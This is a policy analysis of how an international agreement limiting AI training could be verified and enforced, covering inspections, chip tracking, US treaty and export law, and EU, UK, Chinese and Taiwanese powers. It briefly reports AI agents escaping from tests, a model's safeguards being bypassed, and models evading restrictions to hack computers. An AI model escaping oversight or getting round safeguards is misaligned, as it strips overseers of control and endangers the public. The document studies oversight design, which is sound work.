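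In one model of arms agreements, a state that cheats has a chance λ of finishing a weapon in each period. If it doesn't finish, its rival has a chance τ of detecting the attempt. A finished weapon becomes known at once, so the cheating state loses the benefits of the deal with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). The case for letting inspectors in is that they can raise τ. If λ is 5%, raising τ from 10% to 80% raises the probability of losing those benefits from about 15% to 81%. But openness may also weaken the host in a future conflict and strengthen its rival. If this shift in power is large enough, one side does better by breaking the deal, and there may be no level of access that both governments can accept.

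An AI agreement could depend even more on inspections, because a state could keep a finished model secret. The state would then lose the deal only if someone detected its cheating.

Coe and Vaynman find the conflict in the international effort to disarm Iraq, in the failed talks on conventional arms between the world wars, and throughout the Cold War. Most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help. Between the wars, governments did limit the building of large warships, which spies could count. Spies could also count very large data centres, but it would be much harder for them to learn from outside what the chips are doing.

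The article in War on the Rocks applies the argument to AI. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might need to know how many chips a state has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts could show how quickly the state could gather computing capacity in a crisis, and which sites support its military. The article therefore proposes a requirement called filterability, under which the finding about compliance must be separable from all other information. The host must also be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, rather than rely on a promise to ignore everything else.

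The design by Cankaya and colleagues would meet part of this requirement. It splits the light in the optical fibre that carries the hashes, so the operator gets a copy of everything the inspectors receive. MIRI's draft meets the requirement poorly, since two governments get the technical body's information unfiltered. Even narrow compliance reports might reveal how often a company runs experiments, and future AI systems may be able to infer more from stored reports than today's can. Deleting old reports would reduce that risk but make it harder to reopen a case. War on the Rocks calls it conjecture whether AI monitoring could achieve filterability against a determined state.

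### Auditors inside the companies

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, August 2026) argues that governments don't need to wait for better technology. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese auditors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they could not change anything. The companies already collect most of this information for their own purposes, and AI systems could help the auditors search it.

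Letting auditors read a team's messages would solve several of the problems with sensors. A power measurement may show that a chip is training something, but an auditor can find out from the messages what the training is for. Governments could then enforce detailed rules, such as limits on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. The proposal would probably work at a company that both governments know about, and it could start much sooner than a system that relied on new hardware.

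It achieves this by giving up on filterability. AI Frontiers replies that companies' secrets are poorly protected anyway, because employees change jobs and states can bribe insiders or break into networks. This is a fair point about trade secrets, although a government that can steal some slowly would still gain from reading them all at once. The reply is weaker on security. AI Frontiers suggests that if one country refused inspections, the other could slow it down by sabotaging its training runs. Auditors who had spent a year inside the data centres would know how to do that, which is the danger Coe and Vaynman describe.

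Undeclared sites are harder to monitor because auditors can't read the records of a company they don't know about. AI Frontiers proposes requiring the main chipmakers to hand over their production and sales records, comparing these with the chips at declared sites, and using satellite images and electricity data as a further check.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think tracking could work for new chips, since only a few companies can make them. They expect the search for existing hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computing. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15%. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments with access to sales records should do better. Satellites reliably find data centres above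 about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit the treaty sets. On MIRI's assumptions, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s, a tenth of the size that satellites reliably find, would reach MIRI's 10^24 FLOP ceiling in about 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Auditors and satellites together could therefore support a ban on the largest runs much better than they could support MIRI's ceiling.

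A ban on research would be even harder to check. Scher cites a finding that around half of the innovations used in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. A secret project would also need skilled people, and auditors might notice if a company's best researchers left without explanation. But Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect, so there would be fewer such departures to notice.

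## How the United States would turn a request into an order on a company

To carry out a control request or admit inspectors, the US government would have to turn its treaty promise into a duty under American law. This usually requires an implementing law, a national authority to administer it, an order or warrant addressed to the company, and a penalty for disobeying. The table compares a treaty that has all of these with MIRI's November draft.

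| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI's November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty duty | Ban chemical weapons and admit inspectors | Prevent banned training and research, and admit inspectors |
| Implementing law | An Act of Congress from 1998 | Congress would have to pass one |
| National authority | The State Department | An agency for research; none specified for training |
| Order or warrant | A judge's warrant, if a company refuses inspectors | Left to each country |
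| Penalty | Fines and prison | Left to each country, but enough to deter banned research |

Article IX of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires each party to create or empower a domestic agency. The agency would keep in touch with researchers whose work is close to the banned kinds, punish those who do banned research, and run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. Each party must also pass any laws needed to impose the penalties.

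But Article IX covers only research. Under Article IV, which covers training, each state promises not to permit runs above the ceiling but chooses how to prevent them. A government could therefore set up its Article IX agency on time and still have no official with the power to pause a training run.

### Why a company could ignore an international order

The US Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but American courts apply a treaty directly only if it is self-executing. Any other treaty is a promise that Congress has to carry out by passing a law. The Supreme Court has drawn this distinction since 1829. When the Senate approves a treaty, it often declares that the treaty is not self-executing. Lawyers generally agree that a treaty can't create a federal crime by itself, so criminal penalties need a statute even if the treaty is self-executing.

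*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows what this means for an international order. The International Court of Justice had ruled in 2004 that the United States had broken a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexican prisoners that they could contact their consulate. It required American courts to review their convictions and sentences. José Medellín, one of the 51, was on death row in Texas. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to give effect to the ruling, and Texas refused.

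The US Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. Nobody disputed that the United States had a duty under international law to comply. But in the UN Charter each member only "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The majority read this as a promise of future action by the government, which American judges could not enforce. It also held that the President can't turn such a promise into domestic law without Congress. Congress did not act, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

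A pause order from MIRI's technical body would be in a similar position. The United States might have a clear duty to stop the training run, and the President might want to comply, but without a statute the company could continue it.

Drafters could try to make the treaty self-executing by addressing its duties to companies and courts. The Senate could still declare it non-self-executing, and the treaty would have to specify details that the United States normally leaves to legislation, such as which official signs the order and which court hears an appeal.

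### Three ways to conclude an agreement

The President could join an AI agreement by any of three routes:

- **A treaty** in the constitutional sense needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present, which means 67 if all 100 vote.
- **A congressional-executive agreement** needs a majority in both houses of Congress. Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement on Soviet and American missiles this way.
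- **A sole executive agreement** needs only the President, who must rely on powers that the Constitution gives to the office.

All three can bind the United States internationally. A political commitment, such as the 2015 Iran deal, does not, and Trump left that deal in 2018 without breaking American law.

The President has fewer options for arms control agreements. A federal statute forbids agreements that would limit American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" unless they take the form of a treaty or Congress authorises them by law. Whether an AI training run counts as an armament is debatable, but senators who opposed an agreement would surely argue that it does.

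The congressional-executive route is probably the most practical, because one bill could approve the agreement and give an agency the powers to carry it out. Without Congress's approval, the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November would be at most a sole executive agreement. The Supreme Court has let presidents use such agreements to settle financial claims with other countries, but in *Medellín* it declined to let that practice justify a president's orders to state courts. The Court would probably be at least as reluctant to let a sole executive agreement stop a company's research.

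### When the Director-General changes a threshold

Suppose Congress passes a law banning runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the Director-General then uses the emergency power to lower the ceiling to 10^23 for thirty days. A federal appeals court in Washington considered a similar problem in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006).

The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the layer, bans most uses of the pesticide but lets the parties approve "critical uses" at their meetings. The parties approved an amount for the United States and agreed that users should draw on existing stocks before anyone produced more. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that a rule issued by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed more new production than the parties' decision did.

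The court held that the decision was not law that American judges could enforce. The Senate had ratified the protocol and Congress had passed legislation to carry it out, but neither had approved what the parties decided later. The court thought that if such decisions automatically became law, Congress would have handed its lawmaking power to an international body, raising serious constitutional problems. It therefore treated the decision as a political commitment.

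An American developer could make the same argument if the Director-General lowered the limit. It would have to obey the 10^24 limit in the statute but could ignore the lower one until an American official adopted it.

The Clean Air Act offers a way around this. If the parties to the Montreal Protocol speed up the phase-out of a chemical, the Act requires the EPA to issue a rule speeding up the American schedule too. An AI statute could similarly require an agency to adopt a new threshold within, say, 24 hours unless the President objected. Agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments, which takes months, but they can skip this when they have good cause. A company could still challenge the rule, but the rule would be an American decision made under an American statute.

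Congress has occasionally gone further. Under the North American free trade agreements, it required US trade agencies to follow the rulings of panels that include foreign members in disputes over certain import duties. Opponents challenged this as unconstitutional, but their cases ended without a ruling on the question. Congress could make the technical body's pause orders binding in the same way, but a company could then use a serious constitutional argument to delay them, so it looks safer to have an American official decide each time.

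### The chemical weapons law as a model

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act is the closest American model for AI inspections. The United States joined the convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the Act until October 1998, and international inspectors didn't start visiting American chemical companies until 2000. For about three years, the United States could not fully comply with the treaty. An AI developer could complete dozens of training runs during a similar gap.

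Under the Act, the government first asks the owner of a site for consent, which the owner can refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses, the government must get a warrant from a federal magistrate judge. For a routine inspection, it needs an administrative warrant, which it gets by showing that the site is subject to inspection and that the inspection follows the rules. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that inspectors will find evidence of a violation.

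The need for warrants comes from the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing firm turned away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court ruled for the owner, but added that the government could get a warrant without evidence against a firm if it had chosen that firm under a neutral inspection plan. A treaty can't remove this protection, because the Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements can't override constitutional rights.

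Industries with a long history of close regulation are an exception. In 2015 the Court counted only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. AI training would be hard to add to that list today, though a licensing system with regular inspections might eventually make that easier.

Routine visits to declared data centres should therefore be straightforward. Challenge inspections would be much harder, because the evidence might be a Chinese satellite image or a secret American source, and a vote of the Executive Council is not probable cause. A judge could reject the warrant application, and the United States would then be in breach even though every American official had acted lawfully. A judge can issue a warrant within hours, so the government could meet MIRI's 24-hour deadline if it has enough evidence when it applies.

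The penalties for refusing inspectors would need to be higher for AI. The Act set a civil fine of up to $25,000 for each day that someone obstructs an authorised inspection, and up to a year in prison for doing so knowingly. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a cluster of 10,000 costs $480,000 a day to run. The fine would add about 5% to that, and a developer near the end of an important run might willingly pay it. The threat of prison would probably deter managers more.

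### Two exceptions for national security

The convention gives the United States no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but the Act lets the President deny any request to inspect an American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The Act doesn't require the President to offer inspectors another way to resolve their concern. A denial would probably break the treaty, but it would be legal under US law, and no company could be punished for it.

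The US Additional Protocol with the IAEA, in force since 2009, excludes access to activities "with direct national security significance" and to the places and information associated with them. The United States can therefore keep inspectors out of those places without breaching its obligations.

If an AI agreement had an exclusion in its text, other governments would at least know about it before they signed. But an exclusion for "associated" places could cover any data centre where military and commercial work share chips, and China would presumably want the same exclusion. The President's power in the chemical weapons law may do less damage, because a President who uses it has to accept the political consequences of breaching the treaty.

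The Act also forbids sending chemical samples taken in the United States to a laboratory abroad. Congress could apply the same rule to AI models, but that would conflict with MIRI's draft, which lets the technical body ask for a copy of a half-trained model.

Existing export law might block such a request. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers a model's weights the clearest example of AI technology that export controls can cover. If the government placed a model's weights under export controls, the company would need a licence to send a copy abroad. It would also need one to give a copy to a foreign inspector inside the United States, because the law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country. A law implementing the treaty would need to exempt inspections from this rule.

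### What the government might have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property. A company could claim that a pause order took its data centre, or that inspectors took its secrets.

The takings claim over the data centre would be weak if the pause were short. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Courts weigh the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably expect when investing, and the kind of government action. A developer whose chips stood idle for a week would probably get no compensation. One that had to switch them off permanently, as MIRI's technical body could require, would have a better case. The government could still reply that nobody has a right to use property dangerously.

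The Court decided in a 1984 case about pesticide data that trade secrets are also property. If the technical body passed a company's training methods to a Chinese competitor, the company might have a strong claim. International inspectors usually have immunity from lawsuits, so the chemical weapons law lets companies claim compensation from the US government for property that the inspectors take.

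A claim for compensation doesn't normally block an order, because the owner can be paid later. This suits a pause request, since the training run can stop at once while a court spends years deciding how much the owner is owed.

### How Washington cut off two AI models in June 2026

The US government can already issue an order that takes a company's AI models offline. In early June 2026, the White House chose a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing, as Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a mandatory power against Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and its order took both models offline for 18 days.

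The dispute began when another company reported that it had got past the models' safeguards. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the flaw could allow the model to be used as a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the flaw had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

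Rozenshtein reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The company then needed a licence before any export or transfer of the models. This included access by its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

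Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence to export something. The letter takes effect without a public rule or a court's approval. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but never one this broad. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the department's export-control bureau later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and didn't have to.

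The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by customers from listed countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. It also cited a statutory power to impose interim controls on emerging technology.

The harder question is whether using a model over the internet involves an export at all. For foreigners inside the United States, the rules require a "release" of technology. Someone who types a question into Fable sees the answer but never the weights or the code, and the government has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could argue that foreign companies can extract the technology indirectly by training their own models on the replies. But the rules don't treat giving a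 compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert might reconstruct the source code from it. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, 11 days after the letter, but no court settled the question before Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June. On 26 June he had already let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable with extra cybersecurity safeguards.

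Despite the order's weak legal basis, Anthropic obeyed it while negotiating. It had good reason to, since wilful violations of the export statute can bring up to 20 years in prison. But Lutnick's order only restricted who could receive or use two finished models. It would not have stopped Anthropic from training a new model with American staff in an American data centre, and most control requests would concern that kind of training.

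### What other powers exist now

The government's other existing powers are poorly suited to a domestic training run. The President can use emergency economic powers to block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, but an American company training on its own chips may have no foreign party to block. The Defense Production Act lets the President put defence orders ahead of other work. The government might try to use this power to fill a data centre with defence work and leave no room for the run, although nobody has tested this in court. President Biden also used the Act in 2023 to make developers report runs above 10^26 FLOP, a requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025.

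Scher and colleagues list other American laws that could help restrict research. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, for example, the government can forbid inventors to disclose or use an invention described in a patent application. But a developer can avoid this by not applying for a patent.

Without a statute, the President's legal authority to issue such an order would be weak. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A district judge ruled against him three weeks later, and the Supreme Court did the same within two months of the seizure, because no law had given him the power. A court would also ask which law allowed an order to stop a training run, even though such an order would not seize anything.

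### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would add

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would fill much of this gap. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

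The bill would ban superintelligence and any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic." According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, inside a company or outside it.

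Reason objects that this would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors themselves said in September that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are listed traits. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. People could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, calls a "corporate death penalty".

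Wording as broad as "could lead to" would give officials a reason to stop almost any advanced run, but judges might read it narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had used the chemical weapons law against a woman who spread irritating chemicals on a rival's door handle and mailbox. The chemicals met the law's literal definition of a chemical weapon, but the Supreme Court refused to apply the law to a local assault that caused a minor burn. A violation of MIRI's FLOP ceiling would be much easier to prove in a criminal trial.

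The bill would help with an international request only indirectly. It would make it US policy to seek agreements against superintelligence, and its new department could serve as the national authority. According to the summary, the department would also monitor advanced systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The summary does not mention access for foreign inspectors or a duty to act on an international body's request. Congress would have to add both once there was a treaty to carry out.

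The Sanders-Casar bill would also need a different political climate. The day before it was introduced, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence and not "rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Casar has since suggested a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), and he thinks some Republicans might support it. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes another pending bill, which would create a Department of Energy programme to evaluate advanced AI. That bill focuses on testing before deployment, so it would be less useful for stopping a training run.

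Some of the industry might accept a statute. Days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a process. Both proposals concern finished models, so a law based on them would need a separate provision giving the government power over training.

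### One pause request, from receipt to lawsuit

Suppose the United States has joined MIRI's agreement and Congress has passed a law to carry it out. A company in Texas is halfway through a six-day training run on 1,000 H100s when the technical body sends the State Department an order to pause the run.

The White House first decides whether to veto the order. If it doesn't, the national authority checks that the order concerns a run covered by the statute. It also reviews the evidence for itself, because a court is more likely to uphold an American agency's own finding than one copied from someone else. An official then signs a domestic order to stop the run and preserve its records. This order goes to the developer and, if the chips are rented, to the data centre's owner, who can cut off access if the developer does nothing.

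Stopping a training run is technically easy because the developer can save a copy of the half-trained model and continue from it later. At $2 an hour per chip, leaving 1,000 chips idle costs about $48,000 a day, so a company that expects a short pause might simply comply. With 100,000 chips, the cost would be $4.8 million a day, and a rival might release a similar model in the meantime.

A company contesting the order would ask a federal judge to suspend it while the case proceeded. The judge would consider whether the company was likely to win, whether it would meanwhile suffer harm that money couldn't repair, and whether a suspension would serve the public interest. The company might argue that "worrisome" capabilities are too vague a reason, that the agency had merely obeyed a foreign body, or that the order restricted its freedom of speech. Judges tend to defer to the government on national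 security, and lost computing time is mostly a financial harm, so the company would probably lose at this stage if the agency had explained its decision.

But if the judge did suspend the order, the run would need only about three more days to finish. The government could appeal within hours, though the appeal might come too late. Congress could reduce this risk by sending such cases directly to an appeals court and keeping the order in force for a fixed period, perhaps ten days, while the court considered the case.

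Without an implementing law, the State Department would receive the same request but could do little more than ask the company to comply. Anthropic refused a similar request in June. The President could try an export-control letter, which would cut off foreign staff and customers, but American engineers could still finish the run. The United States would then have broken the agreement even though the company had broken no American law.

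## How other host states would carry out a request

Officials in host states other than the United States might also lack the power to carry out a control request. The table compares what officials in four other jurisdictions could stop an AI company from doing under existing law.

| Host | Who could act | Law | What they could stop | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | European Commission | AI Act | A model's release in the EU; probably not its training | No fixed wait for an urgent order |
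| United Kingdom | Ministers | Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Almost any activity, in an emergency | Perhaps within a day, but untested |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China | 2023 rules on generative AI | AI services for the Chinese public | Two days in a comparable case |
| Taiwan | Trade officials | Foreign Trade Act | Exports of advanced chips | As soon as they refuse a permit |

No legislature wrote any of these laws to stop a training run. The EU has the most detailed powers over AI models, but they mostly apply to models that are on sale. Britain's chemical weapons law is probably the best one to copy for inspections.

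### The EU's powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

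Articles 91, 92 and 93 of the EU AI Act set out the European Commission's main powers under the Act. The Commission can request documents, evaluate a model, and request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores them up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

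The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for a model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the company's own employees can use. Evaluators can also make the company switch off logs that would record their activity.

The same regulation contains the AI Act system's closest equivalent to an emergency control request. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. A fine takes longer, because the company must have at least 21 days to answer the Commission's findings. Under MIRI's assumptions, 10,000 H100s could perform 18 times as much computation in that time as the 10^24 FLOP ceiling allows.

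But a company could keep a model off the European market and go on training it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Act would not apply during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face.

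However, KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* points out that Article 55 also requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that come from development. The Commission could argue that pausing a run is one way to reduce such a risk. The company would reply that the Act doesn't yet cover its unfinished model, and the EU's courts would have to decide.

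### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Some concerned safety and outside testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

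On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about agents that had escaped from tests. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, 18 days after the questions.

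The Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. That would be around five months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. This would be far too slow for a pause request, but the Commission was investigating past events and had not used its power to act urgently.

The Commission also depends heavily on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter asking the EU to build its own capacity to check companies' claims, including claims about how much computation they use.

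Under *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a recent addition to the EU AI Act, AI Office officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, national authorities must help and can call the police. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary. The power covers certain AI systems, such as a chatbot from the company that made its underlying model, but not models as such, so it would be a weak basis for inspecting a training run.

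If the EU joined an AI treaty, the treaty would bind its institutions and its member states. The AI Act excludes military and national security uses, which remain each government's responsibility. A request about a commercial model could go to the Commission, but one about a French military data centre would have to go to the French government.

### Euratom's inspectors

The EU's nuclear inspectors have much stronger powers. Euratom, the European atomic energy community, has had its own inspection system since the late 1950s. The inspectors work for the Commission and check that companies use nuclear material as declared. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), they have access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need. A member state can send officials to accompany the inspectors, but the officials may not delay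 them.

Under Euratom, if someone refuses to let inspectors in, the Commission asks the President of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. National authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get in. When Britain belonged to Euratom, its High Court could register such an order and then require anyone to help carry it out.

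In three days, 10,000 H100s could do about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so an AI version would often need the emergency procedure. Even so, an inspector with these powers could reach an undeclared data centre sooner than the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

Euratom also has something close to a control request. The Commission can direct a member state to end a company's breach by a set date, and can take the state straight to the Court of Justice if the state doesn't comply. It can also penalise the company directly, with penalties ranging from a warning to the removal of its nuclear material. One of these penalties is to put the company under outside management for up to four months. An outside manager at a data centre could stop a training run without the owner's cooperation.

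The Commission used its power to punish companies in August 1990, when it took a decision under this article against a German company. The company challenged the decision in court (Lexploria, *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities*, 1990). An appeal normally suspends the penalty unless the court orders otherwise. Drafters of an AI treaty would want the opposite rule, since a training run could finish during the appeal.

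Euratom would be hard to copy worldwide because its members already accept the rulings of a common court, and the United States and China have no such court. Even within Europe, Euratom's inspections don't cover material being processed for defence purposes or stored for those purposes in a military establishment.

### Britain's chemical weapons law

In Britain, a treaty doesn't change domestic law until Parliament passes an Act. For chemical inspections, Parliament passed the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, which lets a minister decide whether to authorise an inspection. The minister signs an authorisation that names the inspectors and describes the area, and the inspectors can then use all the rights of entry that the convention gives them. Police officers may use reasonable force to help. The minister can extend the area during the inspection.

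A British minister can authorise an inspection without a judge's warrant, which the American government needs when an owner refuses. No court case can delay the inspection, so a minister could sign an authorisation within hours of a request and the company could contest it later. This would suit AI well, although it gives an innocent company little protection in the meantime. The penalty for obstruction is only a fine, but this probably matters less when police are present.

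Under the Act, the minister "may" authorise an inspection, so a minister who disagreed with a request could decline. Britain would then be in breach of the treaty, even though nobody had broken the Act. An AI law could use "must" instead, perhaps with a narrow exception for national security.

The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* also provides for notices requiring the destruction or alteration of suspicious equipment and buildings, for action if someone ignores a notice, and for compensation. An AI law could use the same sequence for a pause, with an order to stop the run, a power to disconnect the chips if the company refuses, and compensation if the suspicion proves wrong.

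By contrast, Britain's main AI testing body, the government's AI Security Institute, tests advanced models that companies agree to share with it. Its staff might well discover that a model is dangerous, but the voluntary arrangement gives them no power to stop its training. In July 2024 the government promised to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

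British ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary regulations prohibiting almost any activity if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare in Britain and existing law isn't enough. The regulations last up to 30 days, the same limit as for a threshold change by the Director-General in MIRI's proposed treaty, but they lapse sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them within seven days. No government used this power in the Act's first 20 years, even during COVID-19, and a court might doubt that an unfinished model in a data centre is an emergency.

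### China's powers to stop a company

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties. The constitution doesn't settle whether a ratified treaty applies directly to companies, so the government usually issues domestic rules as well. A 2023 law on foreign relations requires the state to carry out its treaties but forbids doing so in ways that harm sovereignty, national security or the public interest. Officials could cite that law at home to justify turning inspectors away, but it would not excuse a breach under international law.

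China's cabinet, the State Council, issued regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, before China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997. The United States passed its law only after joining. China's national authority, which deals with the OPCW, is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. An existing ministry could take on the same role for AI, so China would not have to set up a new agency first.

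China also has rules specific to AI. Under measures in force since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and other regulators can inspect companies that offer generative AI to the public. They can require a company to explain its training data and algorithms, and can suspend its service. The measures don't apply to developers that offer no service to the public in China, so a model still in training may fall outside them, as in the EU.

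This gap probably matters less in China, because officials have many other ways to pressure a company and courts rarely stop them. In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration announced a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi, days after Didi had sold shares in New York. Two days later it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. China's leaders could probably stop a training run at least as quickly. Outsiders would have more trouble confirming that the run had stopped and had not resumed elsewhere. China would also need a new rule to let foreign inspectors in, because the AI measures give powers only to Chinese regulators.

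### Taiwan and the chip factories

Taiwan matters mainly because its company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Under MIRI's November draft, any factory that inspectors can't monitor has to stop making such chips. But China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and would not sign a treaty that Taiwan joined as a separate state.

The IAEA has dealt with this problem since 1971, when the People's Republic of China took over China's seat at the United Nations. Taiwan had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty the year before, but most governments no longer count it as a party. IAEA inspectors kept visiting Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement between the agency, Taiwan and the United States. The IAEA describes its relations with the Taiwanese authorities as non-governmental, which lets the inspections continue without implying that Taiwan is a state.

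The United States had leverage because Taiwan relied on it for nuclear fuel and protection. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States. The American government then demanded that Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor, and Taiwan did so. This closely resembled a successful control request, but it came from an ally Taiwan could hardly refuse rather than from the IAEA.

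Scher and colleagues propose using the same three-way arrangement for chip production. The agency's inspectors could count chips as they left TSMC's factories, with the United States as the third party. China's role would be the hardest question, because Taiwan would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials into its most valuable factories. If it kept them out, China would have to rely on counts by the agency and the United States. Inspectors from other countries and sealed cameras might make those counts easier to believe.

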